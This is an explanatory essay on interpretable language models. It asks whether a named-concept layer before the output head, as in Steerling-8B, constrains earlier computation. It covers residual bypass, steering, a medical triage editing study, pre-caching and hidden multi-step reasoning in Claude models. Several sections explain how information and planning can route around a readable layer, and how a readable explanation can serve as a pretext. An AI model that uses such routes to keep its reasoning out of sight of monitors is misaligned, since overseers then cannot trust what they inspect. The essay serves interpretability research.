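# Does a readable final layer constrain the reasoning that comes before it?

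## What is a readable last layer, and what could it constrain?

A readable last layer sits at the end of a language model's computation, just before the output, and represents the model's internal state as a list of concepts with human names, such as "investing" or "formal tone". In most language models, the corresponding numbers have no names. Engineers choose how such a model learns but not what it learns, and a researcher who wants to know why it produced a given sentence has to work backwards from unlabelled numbers. The alternative is to build the names in during training. Guide Labs has scaled this approach to eight billion parameters with Steerling-8B (2026).

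How much the names reveal about the rest of the model is a separate question. Imagine a lending office that must state its reasons on a form before it acts. An officer studies each application and fills in the form's fixed boxes, and a cashier pays out or refuses based only on the form. Anyone can read the form, but it need not show how the officer reasoned before filling it in. Following a language model from one word to the next helps show which part of it corresponds to the officer.

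### From one token to the next

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. Given the text "The robin has a red", a transformer computes its prediction for the next token at the position of "red".

The model first looks up an embedding for "red", a list of numbers (usually several thousand) that it learned in training. This list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions, so that the numbers at "red" come to reflect that the sentence is about a robin. The feed-forward part, also called a multi-layer perceptron, transforms the list at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, associate this second part with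 transforming features and retrieving facts. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its result to what is already there:

state after a layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the list of numbers at one position after one layer. After the twentieth layer, it is the sum of the original embedding and forty contributions.

The language-model head comes after the last layer and holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. To score the token "breast", the head multiplies the final hidden state by the row for "breast", entry by entry, and adds up the products to get that token's logit. A function called softmax turns all the logits into probabilities. The model then samples one token, appends it to the text, and runs again for the next position.

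The head is a single linear map, so most of the computation that favours "breast" over "car" has to happen in the layers before it. The logit lens gives a rough view of this computation by applying the head to hidden states from earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that receives the sequence A B C A B. The token C may enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reach first place only at the final layer. They warn that earlier hidden states may not be in the format the head was trained on, and that the method recovers information without testing whether the model uses it.

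Attention leaves stored results behind. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) explains that every layer computes three further lists for each token. The query stands for the information sought at that position, the key for what the position has to offer, and the value for the content it contributes. The layer compares the current query with the keys of all tokens so far, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Since past keys and values do not change, the model keeps them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache holds entries from every layer, including layers far below the head. In the lending office, these entries would be the officer's own notes on earlier applications, which stay in a drawer and never go to the cashier.

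### The concept bottleneck

The idea of forcing a prediction through named concepts is older than large language models. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave it its current form for image recognition. Their model has two halves. A function g maps the input x to a set of concept values, and a function f maps those values to the prediction:

prediction = f(g(x))

The input can influence the prediction only through the concepts. Converting an ordinary network involves resizing one of its layers to have one neuron per concept and adding a training penalty that pushes each neuron towards its own concept.

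One of the two test cases used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, annotated with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Given a photograph of a crow, g should output black wings and the crow's other attributes, and f should predict "crow" from that list. There are three ways to train the pair.

Independent training trains the two halves of the model separately. The first half learns to predict attributes from photographs. The second half learns to predict species from the correct attribute annotations, and receives the first half's predictions, which may be wrong, only when the finished model is used.

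Sequential training starts with the same first half. The second half then learns from the attributes the first half predicts, so it can adapt to typical mistakes, such as missing a wing bar in poor light.

Joint training adjusts both halves at once. It minimises the error on species plus λ times the error on attributes. The model is close to an ordinary network with no concepts when λ is very small, and approaches the result of sequential training when λ is very large.

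| Training | What the species predictor learns from | Species error | Attribute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Correct attributes | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | Predicted attributes | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | Predicted attributes, which training on species can reshape | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | No attributes | 17.5% | none predicted |

Joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy because the goal of naming the species can now alter the attribute values. However, the design is meant to let a person correct a concept and watch the prediction change, and such corrections worked best on the independently trained models. In the second test case, which graded arthritis from knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues trained one joint model with a very small λ. When they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, its error went up slightly. The second half of the model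 had learned to rely on something other than the clinical concepts the neurons were named after.

In the bird model, f was a single linear layer and g was a deep image network, so nearly all of the computation came before the readable layer. Language models with concept layers have the same structure. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) inserted a concept layer into the pretrained model Llama3-8B, just before its final linear layer. Steerling-8B likewise has its concept module between the last transformer layer and the output head.

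Language models differ from bird classifiers in two ways. An image classifier runs once, whereas a language model runs again for each step of its output and draws on its cache each time. Also, no list of named concepts is rich enough to predict every next word, so Sun and colleagues added unlabelled neurons alongside the named ones. Koh and colleagues had already recognized that nobody can cleanly edit a concept if a side channel like this may carry the same information.

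### Three meanings of "constrain"

Requiring a model to express its output in named concepts could constrain it in at least three different ways. A design can impose one of these limits without the others.

The first is a limit on what information reaches the output. The original bottleneck imposes this limit by design, because the species predictor receives only 112 numbers. How tight the limit is depends on how much information those numbers carry. A concept value is usually a real number rather than a yes or no, and it can carry more than its label describes. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) documented this problem, known as leakage. Unlabelled neurons loosen the limit further, because they can pass along extra information in a form people can't read.

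A second meaning concerns what the model computes in all the layers before the readable one. A bottleneck requires these layers to produce good concept values, but nothing in the architecture stops them from computing other things too. Similarly, the officer has to fill in the box for income but can also consider the applicant's postcode.

Requiring a readable layer can still change the upstream layers through training. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting cut-out photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. During training, each species always appeared against its own type of scene, and at test time the researchers reshuffled the scenes. An ordinary network, which could use the scenery as a shortcut to the species, misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the three bottleneck models misidentified between 48% and 50%. Koh and colleagues suggest that this is because species share attributes,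 so a concept like "black wings" appears against many backgrounds in training and is hard to predict from the background. Training on the concepts therefore made the upstream computation rely less on the shortcut, but apparently didn't eliminate that reliance, since the error rate was still nearly half. Koh and colleagues also say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

The third limit is on how long hidden computation can run. Some problems need steps that each use the result of the one before, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to take such steps before it must emit a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this limit measurable. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through an interpretable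 intermediate step, such as the reasoning that many models write out before answering. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) loosely defines it as the longest path through a circuit diagram of the model that avoids every node people can interpret.

For the lending office, this is the time the officer may deliberate between one form and the next. A short limit rules out elaborate schemes, but it doesn't restrict what the officer thinks about, and a quick decision can rest on the postcode as easily as a slow one. The position of the readable points also matters. A concept layer directly before the head comes only one step before a token that people can already read, so it barely shortens the stretch of unlabelled layers. A concept layer halfway up the stack might cut that stretch in two, if its labels were accurate and no information bypassed it.

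### Presence, effect and reason

Statements about a single concept also need care, because the same sentence can express claims that need different evidence. For example, "the model used the concept of risk in this answer" could mean that the concept was present in the hidden state, that it affected the output, or that it was why the model reached that output.

Presence is the easiest to establish. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the hidden state. If it succeeds, the information is there. But that information may have no effect, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

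To show that information in the hidden state affects the model's behaviour, researchers have to intervene on it. One method removes the direction that a probe has found and checks whether the behaviour changes. Another copies the relevant part of the hidden state from one input into the processing of another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. A change in behaviour is good evidence of an effect, as long as the edit did not disturb other concepts. If nothing changes, that is weaker evidence against an effect, because the model may hold the same information in a second place.

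This distinction also applies to named concepts in a last layer. Sun and colleagues worried that the final layer would depend on the unlabelled neurons instead of the named ones, so they added a training procedure that removes concept information from the unlabelled neurons, and compared models with and without it. On encyclopedia texts in fourteen categories, both versions recognised a text's category from their named neurons more than 99% of the time. The researchers then set one category's neuron to a high value and the others to zero, and used a separate classifier to check whether the generated text belonged to that category. It did so 76% of the time with the extra training and 21% of the time without it. The concepts were equally readable in both models, but they had little influence on the text generated by the model without the extra training. The gap was smaller on three other datasets,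 but in the same direction.

The third claim is harder to establish, and a readable last layer does not settle it. Suppose the lending officer dislikes the applicant's postcode, decides to refuse, and ticks "income too low". The cashier sees the tick and withholds the money. The tick had an effect, since the cashier would have paid without it. It may even be accurate, if the applicant's income really is low, but it is not why the office refused. Similarly, a concept value in a language model can raise a token's logit even though the upstream layers set that value because of something unrelated to the concept. Editing the concept at the last layer gives the same result whether it was the reason or a pretext. To tell which it was, we have to trace which inputs and earlier hidden states produced the value.

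Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on Steerling-8B, makes some of these distinctions. It separates the presence of information from its use, and a correct calculation of a concept's effect from a correct description of the concept. In its example, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender, so the label would be incomplete even though the calculated effect on the output would be right. The company describes its interpretability as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

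## What does a readable last layer guarantee in a working language model?

Steerling-8B runs 32 transformer layers before its concept module. It generates text in blocks of 64 positions rather than strictly one token at a time. Each position starts as a mask, a special token that marks it as unfilled. At each step, the model predicts a token for every masked position in the block, keeps its most confident predictions, and runs again to fill the rest. For example, it might fill the gap in "Alice ___ ice cream" with "likes". This method, called masked diffusion, changes little for the concept module, because each masked position still has a final hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, that the model must turn into a score for each of the 100,281 tokens in its vocabulary.

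### How the module splits a hidden state

Guide Labs fixed the list of named concepts before training began. A language model tagged passages from 6.6 million documents, and a clustering procedure grouped the 14 million distinct tags into candidate concepts. After filtering and merging, the list had 33,732 entries. Almost all are topics, such as "mindfulness and relaxation" or "careers in sales and support". Roughly 80 describe tone, 38 concern references to demographic groups, and 8 relate to alignment. Another model then labelled the training text with these concepts, a few sentences at a time.

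These are the known concepts. The module also has 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model forms during training without any labels.

Two small networks read the hidden state h. One produces a score for every known concept and the other for every unknown concept. A function called a sigmoid squeezes each score into a value between 0 and 1, which is the concept's activation. Each concept also has a learned embedding of 4,096 numbers, much like a token's. The module multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds up the results:

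known part = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

unknown part = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …

Here k₁ is the activation of the first known concept and K₁ is its embedding, and u₁ and U₁ are the same for the first unknown concept. The two parts together will not match h exactly, so the module also computes what is missing:

residual = h − known part − unknown part

It passes the sum of all three to the head, which scores each token with that token's row of numbers, W for short. Because this step is linear, every logit splits in the same way:

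logit = (known part · W) + (unknown part · W) + (residual · W)

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. Suppose the logit of "likes" is 6.0. The module might assign 1.5 of this to a concept for food preferences, 1.0 to other known concepts, 3.0 to unknown concepts and 0.5 to the residual. These contributions add up exactly to the logit, and none of them is estimated.

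After pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, Guide Labs trained the model on another 150 billion in a stage it calls mid-training. From then on, the module used only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position, so an account of one logit lists at most 160 concepts. In one published example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contributed most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", but also "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address", presumably because the answer is a numbered list that addresses the user as "you". The unknown concepts have no such names, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes how the company interprets them after training by checking which tokens each embedding favours.

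Guide Labs trains the module with four penalties. The first penalises wrong token predictions, and the second penalises known-concept activations that disagree with the labels on the text. The other two push the unknown part to reproduce whatever the known concepts don't account for and to avoid overlapping with them. These last two adjust only the network behind the unknown concepts, so any pressure on the 32 transformer layers to organise around named concepts must come from the token-prediction and label penalties.

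### The residual puts back what the concepts leave out

The definition of the residual has a consequence that Guide Labs states in an appendix. Adding up the three parts gives

known part + unknown part + (h − known part − unknown part) = h

Unless someone edits a concept, the head receives the exact original hidden state h, so the logits are the same as if the model had sent h straight to the head. In the lending office, the officer now sends the cashier the form and a sealed envelope containing everything the form left out. The cashier uses both, so the form no longer limits what the cashier learns.

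The sum is exact whatever the concepts are. If an engineer replaced every concept embedding with random numbers, the residual would change to compensate, and the sum would still equal each logit. The limit of 160 concepts imposes no constraint either, because whatever it cuts off goes into the residual. Exactness therefore can't show that the concepts are meaningful or that they account for much of the prediction. Guide Labs warns that a dominant residual would leave the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

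In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier version of the design whose module had no residual, so the head received only the known and unknown parts. They reported that models with this module learned almost as well as models without it.

The technical report of June 2026 contains a less favourable comparison. Guide Labs trained a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, with and without the residual. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation from four options, the version with the residual scored about 0.36 and the other about 0.31. Guessing would score 0.25, so leaving out the residual removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The model without the residual also predicted text worse from the start of training and never caught up. The company kept the residual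 in Steerling-8B because of these results.

It is not clear why the two results differ. One possible reason is that the later models compress the embeddings of unknown concepts, which confines the unknown part to 256 dimensions of the 4,096-dimensional space. Guide Labs found that this compression makes a model rely more on its residual. Ismail and colleagues describe no such compression, so their module may have needed a residual less.

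Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model's release in February, reports that removing the residual after training has only a small effect on several benchmarks. A model may depend on the residual much less after training than during it. Benchmarks of this kind are mostly multiple-choice, so a change in the logits only affects the score if it changes which answer ranks highest. The result suggests that most of what these tests require passes through the concepts, whether or not those concepts have names, but it is weaker evidence about information that matters only occasionally.

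Dropout, which randomly blanks out values during training, also partly explains the small effect. Guide Labs applies it to the residual at a rate of 0.1 in pretraining and 0.3 in mid-training, so the head learns to work with an incomplete residual. But dropout operates only in training. Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the page for the released software, shows the known part, the unknown part and the residual being added together before the head, and calls the residual a "small correction term". When the model is run as released, the full hidden state therefore reaches the head.

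### Five conditions for an interpretable model

The exact sum is only part of Guide Labs' case. The technical report calls a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation, if its training satisfies five conditions. The first three concern the model's variables and their effects, and the last two concern what people are told about them.

Nativeness requires the variables in an explanation to be part of the computation that produces the output. The concept activations meet this condition, but they cancel out while the residual is in place, because they enter the sum once through the concepts and once, with the opposite sign, through the residual. They affect the prediction only when dropout removes some of the residual during training or when somebody edits them.

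Agreement requires the explanation to predict what an edit will do, and the module's explanation predicts the immediate change in the logits exactly. Deleting the food-preference concept from the earlier example lowers the logit of "likes" from 6.0 to 4.5, as predicted, provided the editor holds the residual at its old value. Recomputing the residual would add the missing 1.5 back. If the model then writes a different word, later hidden states will change in ways the formula does not describe.

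An edit is valid only if training has prepared the model for edits of that kind. When the edit changes a concept's activation, the new value must stay within the range the model normally produces.

Interpretation requires an accurate description of what each variable encodes, and that accuracy has to be tested empirically. Guide Labs gave nine people word lists for 100 concepts, each containing words that occur unusually often in passages with that concept. They recognised a coherent concept in 55% of their responses and found the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the company's machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for names written by other people. This is good evidence that most of the names suit the text they came from. The participants did not look inside Steerling-8B, so the study doesn't show whether the model's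 variable for "sports" encodes only sports.

Coverage requires that the variables account for a minimum share of the prediction and that the remainder be reported. A designer can set this minimum high or low.

A model can meet all five conditions without revealing how it computed its final hidden state, which is consistent with Guide Labs' statement that it does not claim total mechanistic transparency.

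### Capability and the four metrics

The company's strongest argument is that this much interpretability lowers performance only slightly. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 across seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B at 48.2 and DeepSeek 7B at 49.3, although both used about twice as much computation in training. Its lead depends on one benchmark of school mathematics problems, where it scores 44.4 and they score 13.1 and 17.4. Without that benchmark, both would average slightly more than Steerling-8B. Llama 3 8B averages 60.0 with about sixteen times Steerling-8B's training computation, and LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, averages 61.8 with about twice as much as Steerling-8B.

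Guide Labs also trained families of smaller models with and without the concept module, over a wide range of training budgets. The module made predictions slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale. This is useful for anyone who wants exact accounts of a large model's logits. However, these models kept the residual, so their heads received the whole hidden state. The small decline therefore applies to a module that describes the hidden state without narrowing it. In the HellaSwag comparison, which is better evidence about the effect of narrowing, performance fell substantially.

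To measure interpretability itself, the company uses four metrics.

| Metric | What it compares | After pretraining | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Known activations and the labels on the text | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | The known part and the unknown part | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | What the concepts add to the logits and what the residual adds | 0.851 | 0.876 |
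| Known concept alignment, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | A concept's name and the tokens its embedding favours | 3.73 | 3.77 |

The concept loss is hard to judge on its own, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage and a model can score well by keeping most activations low. A more informative measure is how often the model activates a concept more strongly for a passage that contains it than for one that doesn't. In its February announcement, Guide Labs reports that this happens 96.2% of the time.

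Concept contribution is the metric that comes closest to measuring whether predictions pass through concepts. For each logit, it compares the absolute sizes of the known, unknown and residual contributions and calculates the share that comes from concepts. The average for Steerling-8B is 0.876. This figure combines the named concepts with 101,196 unlabelled ones, so it does not show that named concepts explain 87.6% of a prediction.

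Ignoring the signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown concepts subtract 4, and the residual adds 1. In absolute values, the concept contribution is 9 out of 10, or 0.9. But the logit is only 2, and half of it comes from the residual.

All four metrics improved as Guide Labs trained models with more computation, and the trends from small models roughly predicted the values for Steerling-8B, with a prediction of 0.919 for concept contribution. The company concludes that its models become easier to understand as they become more capable. But it measures all four metrics at the concept module or the head, not on hidden states from earlier layers. A larger model could therefore carry out more elaborate computations in its 32 layers, or in 100, and still score better on all four.

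One of the company's tools, input attribution, does trace outputs back to the prompt. To estimate how much each word affected a logit, it moves gradually from a mask to the actual word and adds up the model's response along the way. Ismail and colleagues apply the same method to concept activations, so a user can see which words in the prompt raised the activation of "Risk and Danger". For the lending office, this would be like learning that the postcode on an application influenced the box for income, without seeing the officer's reasoning in between.

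### Steering with concepts

Steering means pushing the model's writing towards or away from a concept without changing the prompt. To steer towards a concept, Guide Labs adds a multiple of the concept's embedding to the hidden states at masked positions, from a chosen layer onwards. This edit acts on layers before the module, so it tests whether those layers respond sensibly to the same directions that the module uses to describe the final hidden state. The formula for the logits does not cover how earlier layers respond.

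The company tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for the quality of the writing. The last column shows the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
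| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, steering expressed a concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt did, but it made the writing worse. With less frequent concepts, steering often failed altogether, and roughly a third of them never became active in the module, however strong the steering. Guide Labs explains that the model had never encountered such an injection in training. This kind of edit therefore did not yet meet the company's own condition for validity.

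The architecture makes such failures possible because the weights that detect a concept are separate from the embedding the concept contributes. Adding a rare concept's embedding to the hidden state need not trigger its detector. The module could list a concept by name and calculate its exact effect on every logit, even if the layers before it did not use the concept's direction.

Mid-training included four short phases of practice on injected concepts. One penalty trained the module to activate the injected concept, and another trained the model to prefer words typical of it. Afterwards, the target concept became active in a single step at normal strength. The overall scores also improved, but only partly because of this practice. In a shorter experiment, Guide Labs ran the same mid-training with and without the practice phases. The concept score was 1.244 with them and 1.208 without them,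 so ordinary further training was enough to raise it well above 1.072. The phases had a larger effect on quality, which was 1.139 with them and 0.989 without them.

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) separately evaluated steering on 100 concepts, with 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because the prompts and concepts differ, but both evaluations show that the concepts can affect the text.

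Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using this effect for safety. An auditor would look up which concepts contributed to a harmful output and then suppress them while the model generates text. This would work best if the concepts that contributed to the harmful output are also the right ones to change. Even at the head, suppressing a concept by subtracting it can raise the scores of unrelated words.

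### An independent test in medical triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether editing concepts could correct a model's mistakes. They used 400 short medical cases, half written by a physician and half taken from anonymised patient messages. Physicians had judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction. They asked Steerling-8B whether each case needed action, and used a program to search its replies for phrases like "call 911" or "urgent care".

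Before any edits, the model flagged 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and 78 of the 256 harmless cases (30%), so it barely distinguished between the two.

For each case, Basu and colleagues used the other cases to select the 20 known concepts whose activations differed most between the hazards the model had caught and those it had missed. They then overwrote these concepts' activations at every token, trying five values from 0 to 1. They measured the results on the hazards in the physician-written cases. The unedited model had caught 47 of these hazards and missed 85.

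Surprisingly, the best of the five settings switched the hazard-related concepts off. It corrected 17 of the 85 misses but lost 25 of the 47 correct detections. Switching off randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 detections, which was not a statistically significant difference. Raising the selected concepts to high values that the model had produced in correctly detected cases gave a similar result, with 19 corrections and 24 losses.

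Basu and colleagues conclude that the edits disturbed the model's writing in general and did not act on its judgement of the hazard. Some of the changes may instead come from random sampling, which was used for the baseline replies. The model raised the alarm in about 36% of these hazard cases. If each reply were an independent draw with that probability, running the model again without any edit would correct about 36% of the misses and lose about 64% of the detections, close to the 31% and 62% reported for random concepts.

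The researchers attribute the failure to the known concepts contributing almost nothing, since 99.92% of their activations were below 0.01. That figure does not seem enough to support the explanation, because a module that uses 32 of 33,732 known concepts at a time leaves more than 99.9% of them unused by design, and the few it does use could still matter. The result is also consistent with a concept contribution of 0.876, because that figure includes the unknown concepts and the experiment edited only known ones.

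A more informative measurement from the same study is the average activation of the selected concepts, which was 0.053 in hazards the model caught and 0.051 in hazards it missed. The difference between a detection and a miss may have come from chance or from some computation in the earlier layers, but it hardly showed in the concepts an auditor would have consulted.

A more capable model with suitable concepts might respond better to the same edits. Steerling-8B as released is a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, and it was poor at this task even before the edits. Basu and colleagues describe its concept library as medical, but Guide Labs classes only 8% of the concepts under medicine.

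The study also included Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model with no concept module. Its replies caught 45% of the hazards, or 73% when the researchers searched for a wider range of phrases. Yet a probe on its hidden states ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues then took the average difference between its hidden states for detected and missed hazards and added a large multiple of it at a late layer. This change corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost 4 of 65 detections.

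The edits entered the two models at different points. In Qwen, several layers ran after the edit and could respond to it. In Steerling-8B, all 32 layers had already processed the case, so the edit could affect them only through the words the model then wrote. Because the models differ in many ways, this comparison does not establish that one editing method is better than the other.

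## Which computations never pass through the last layer?

Steerling-8B's concept module passes its output only to the head, as does the last layer of any standard transformer. Later tokens cannot attend to that output, so a model can carry information from one token to another without that information appearing in a readable last layer.

### A route around the last layer

In a standard transformer, each position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write out what each part of such a model reads. In simplified form, their two rules are:

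state at layer k, token i = function of the states at layer k − 1, tokens 1 to i

output at token i = function of the state at the last layer, token i

The last-layer state at a token is therefore used only to produce the output at that token. The table applies these rules to a four-layer model that has read three tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output reads | Layer 4 of token 1 | Layer 4 of token 2 | Layer 4 of token 3 |
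| Layer 4 reads | Layer 3 of token 1 | Layer 3 of tokens 1 and 2 | Layer 3 of tokens 1, 2 and 3 |
| Layer 3 reads | Layer 2 of token 1 | Layer 2 of tokens 1 and 2 | Layer 2 of tokens 1, 2 and 3 |
| Layer 2 reads | Layer 1 of token 1 | Layer 1 of tokens 1 and 2 | Layer 1 of tokens 1, 2 and 3 |
| Layer 1 reads | Embedding of token 1 | Embeddings of tokens 1 and 2 | Embeddings of tokens 1, 2 and 3 |

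Suppose this model is writing a line of verse that should end in "rabbit". The three tokens are a line break, "like" and "a", and the next word will be "furry".

At the line break, layer 2 forms a representation of "rabbit". Layers 3 and 4 then prepare the next word, and the head favours "like". At the second token, the head favours "a". At the third token, the attention part of layer 3 compares its query with the keys of all three tokens. The key at the line break matches best, so attention brings in the value from that position, which the model computed from the layer 2 state containing "rabbit". The feed-forward part uses this value to favour words about animals' coats, and after layer 4 the head favours "furry".

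The plan travels from layer 2 of the first token to layer 3 of the third, and from there to the output, without passing through layer 4 of the first token or any layer of the second. A concept layer placed after layer 4 might accurately list "comparisons" at the first token, "articles" at the second and "textures" at the third, without listing anything about a rabbit.

The plan could still show up in the last layer, because layers only add to the state. "Rabbit" remains in the state at the line break unless a later layer cancels it, and a concept layer with a suitable detector might pick it up. But the rest of the line does not depend on whether the plan appears in the last layer. If an engineer deleted the layer 4 state at the line break after the model had chosen "like", the prediction of "furry" would not change. The last layer matters even less when the model reads a prompt, because the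 next token is already there and the model's prediction goes unused.

This also limits what editing the concept layer can do. Suppressing "rabbit" there at the line break would change only the scores for the next word. The cached keys and values come from the layers below, so the plan would still be available to every later token.

The table does not describe Steerling-8B's masked diffusion exactly, but its positions also exchange information through attention before the concept module runs.

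Information on this route can only move upwards, since each layer reads from the one below. A result that first appears in layer 4 can influence later tokens only through the token the model writes, so hidden computation cannot continue indefinitely without passing through one.

### Why a model would prepare for later tokens

Training scores a model on predicting the next token at each position, so it may seem odd for the model to compute anything at the line break that doesn't help predict "like".

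This happens because training signals travel along the same attention paths as information, in the opposite direction. If the model predicts "furry" badly at the third token, training adjusts every computation that fed into that prediction, including the one in layer 2 at the line break. Rofin and colleagues describe a second cause, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute something useful at one position, it may compute the same thing at positions where the result has no immediate use.

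Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much models prepare in this way. They distinguished two explanations for why earlier hidden states help with later tokens. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one token that is irrelevant there but useful later. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what it needs for the current prediction, which happens to be useful later too. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later tokens could not adjust the computation of earlier hidden states. This training doesn't reward pre-caching, but the hidden states it produces can still help with later tokens as breadcrumbs.

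The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model receives a series of random numbers. Usually it only has to repeat the current number, but occasionally it must apply a function (the sine of ten times the number) to each of the previous ten numbers and add the results. For a model with only two layers, the efficient strategy is to compute the function for each number as it arrives and store the result.

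Ordinary models learned to do this, with errors between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. In one version, the task required the sum only 1% of the time, so the model never needed about 90% of the results it might store, but probes showed that the ordinary model computed them anyway.

The effect was much smaller on ordinary text. A myopic version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had a prediction error of 3.40, compared with 3.28 for the normal version. A version that could not use earlier tokens scored 5.33, so pre-caching accounted for only about 6% of the benefit of access to earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues concluded that small language models mostly leave breadcrumbs, but they also found that pre-caching became more important as models grew to 2.8 billion parameters.

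Later results are mixed. Rofin and colleagues trained very small models on children's stories and found a larger gap, with an error of 3.29 for myopic models against 2.53 for ordinary ones. Part of the difference may come from where the two teams blocked the training signal. Wu and colleagues still let later errors train the weights that produce keys and values, but Rofin and colleagues did not. But in a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues found that the features with the strongest signs of pre-caching contributed less than others to predicting future tokens, which they interpret as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

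Breadcrumbs and pre-cached results both reach later tokens through attention, so both bypass the last layer. But breadcrumbs also help with the current prediction, so they are more likely to leave some trace in the last layer at that token. A pre-cached result doesn't affect the current output, so a readable last layer could omit it and still correctly explain the word the model chose.

### Intermediate steps inside a single answer

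A model can also do hidden computation while producing a single word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that the state is Texas.

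The researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or state capitals. They traced which features strengthened which others, then tested the resulting diagram by intervening on the original model.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and the model output other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model produced "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step found in neither the question nor the answer. The model used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step route.

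Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present. A larger test by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, makes it less likely that the Dallas result was an exception. They used a different technique on newer Claude models. For each layer, they calculated how small changes to the hidden state affect, on average, the words the model produces then or later. This gave them a direction in the hidden state for each word in the vocabulary, which they could use to read or edit the state.

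One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The hidden states contained "spider", and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swapping the intermediate step for a random alternative produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8", so the researchers also tried exchanging the answers directly. Exchanging the intermediate step worked only if they did it earlier in the model than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to use "spider" first and work out "8" afterwards, so the step that determines the answer may be finished before the last layer produces its output.

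### Planned words

Rhymes are one way to test whether a hidden state at one token can shape the words that follow. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

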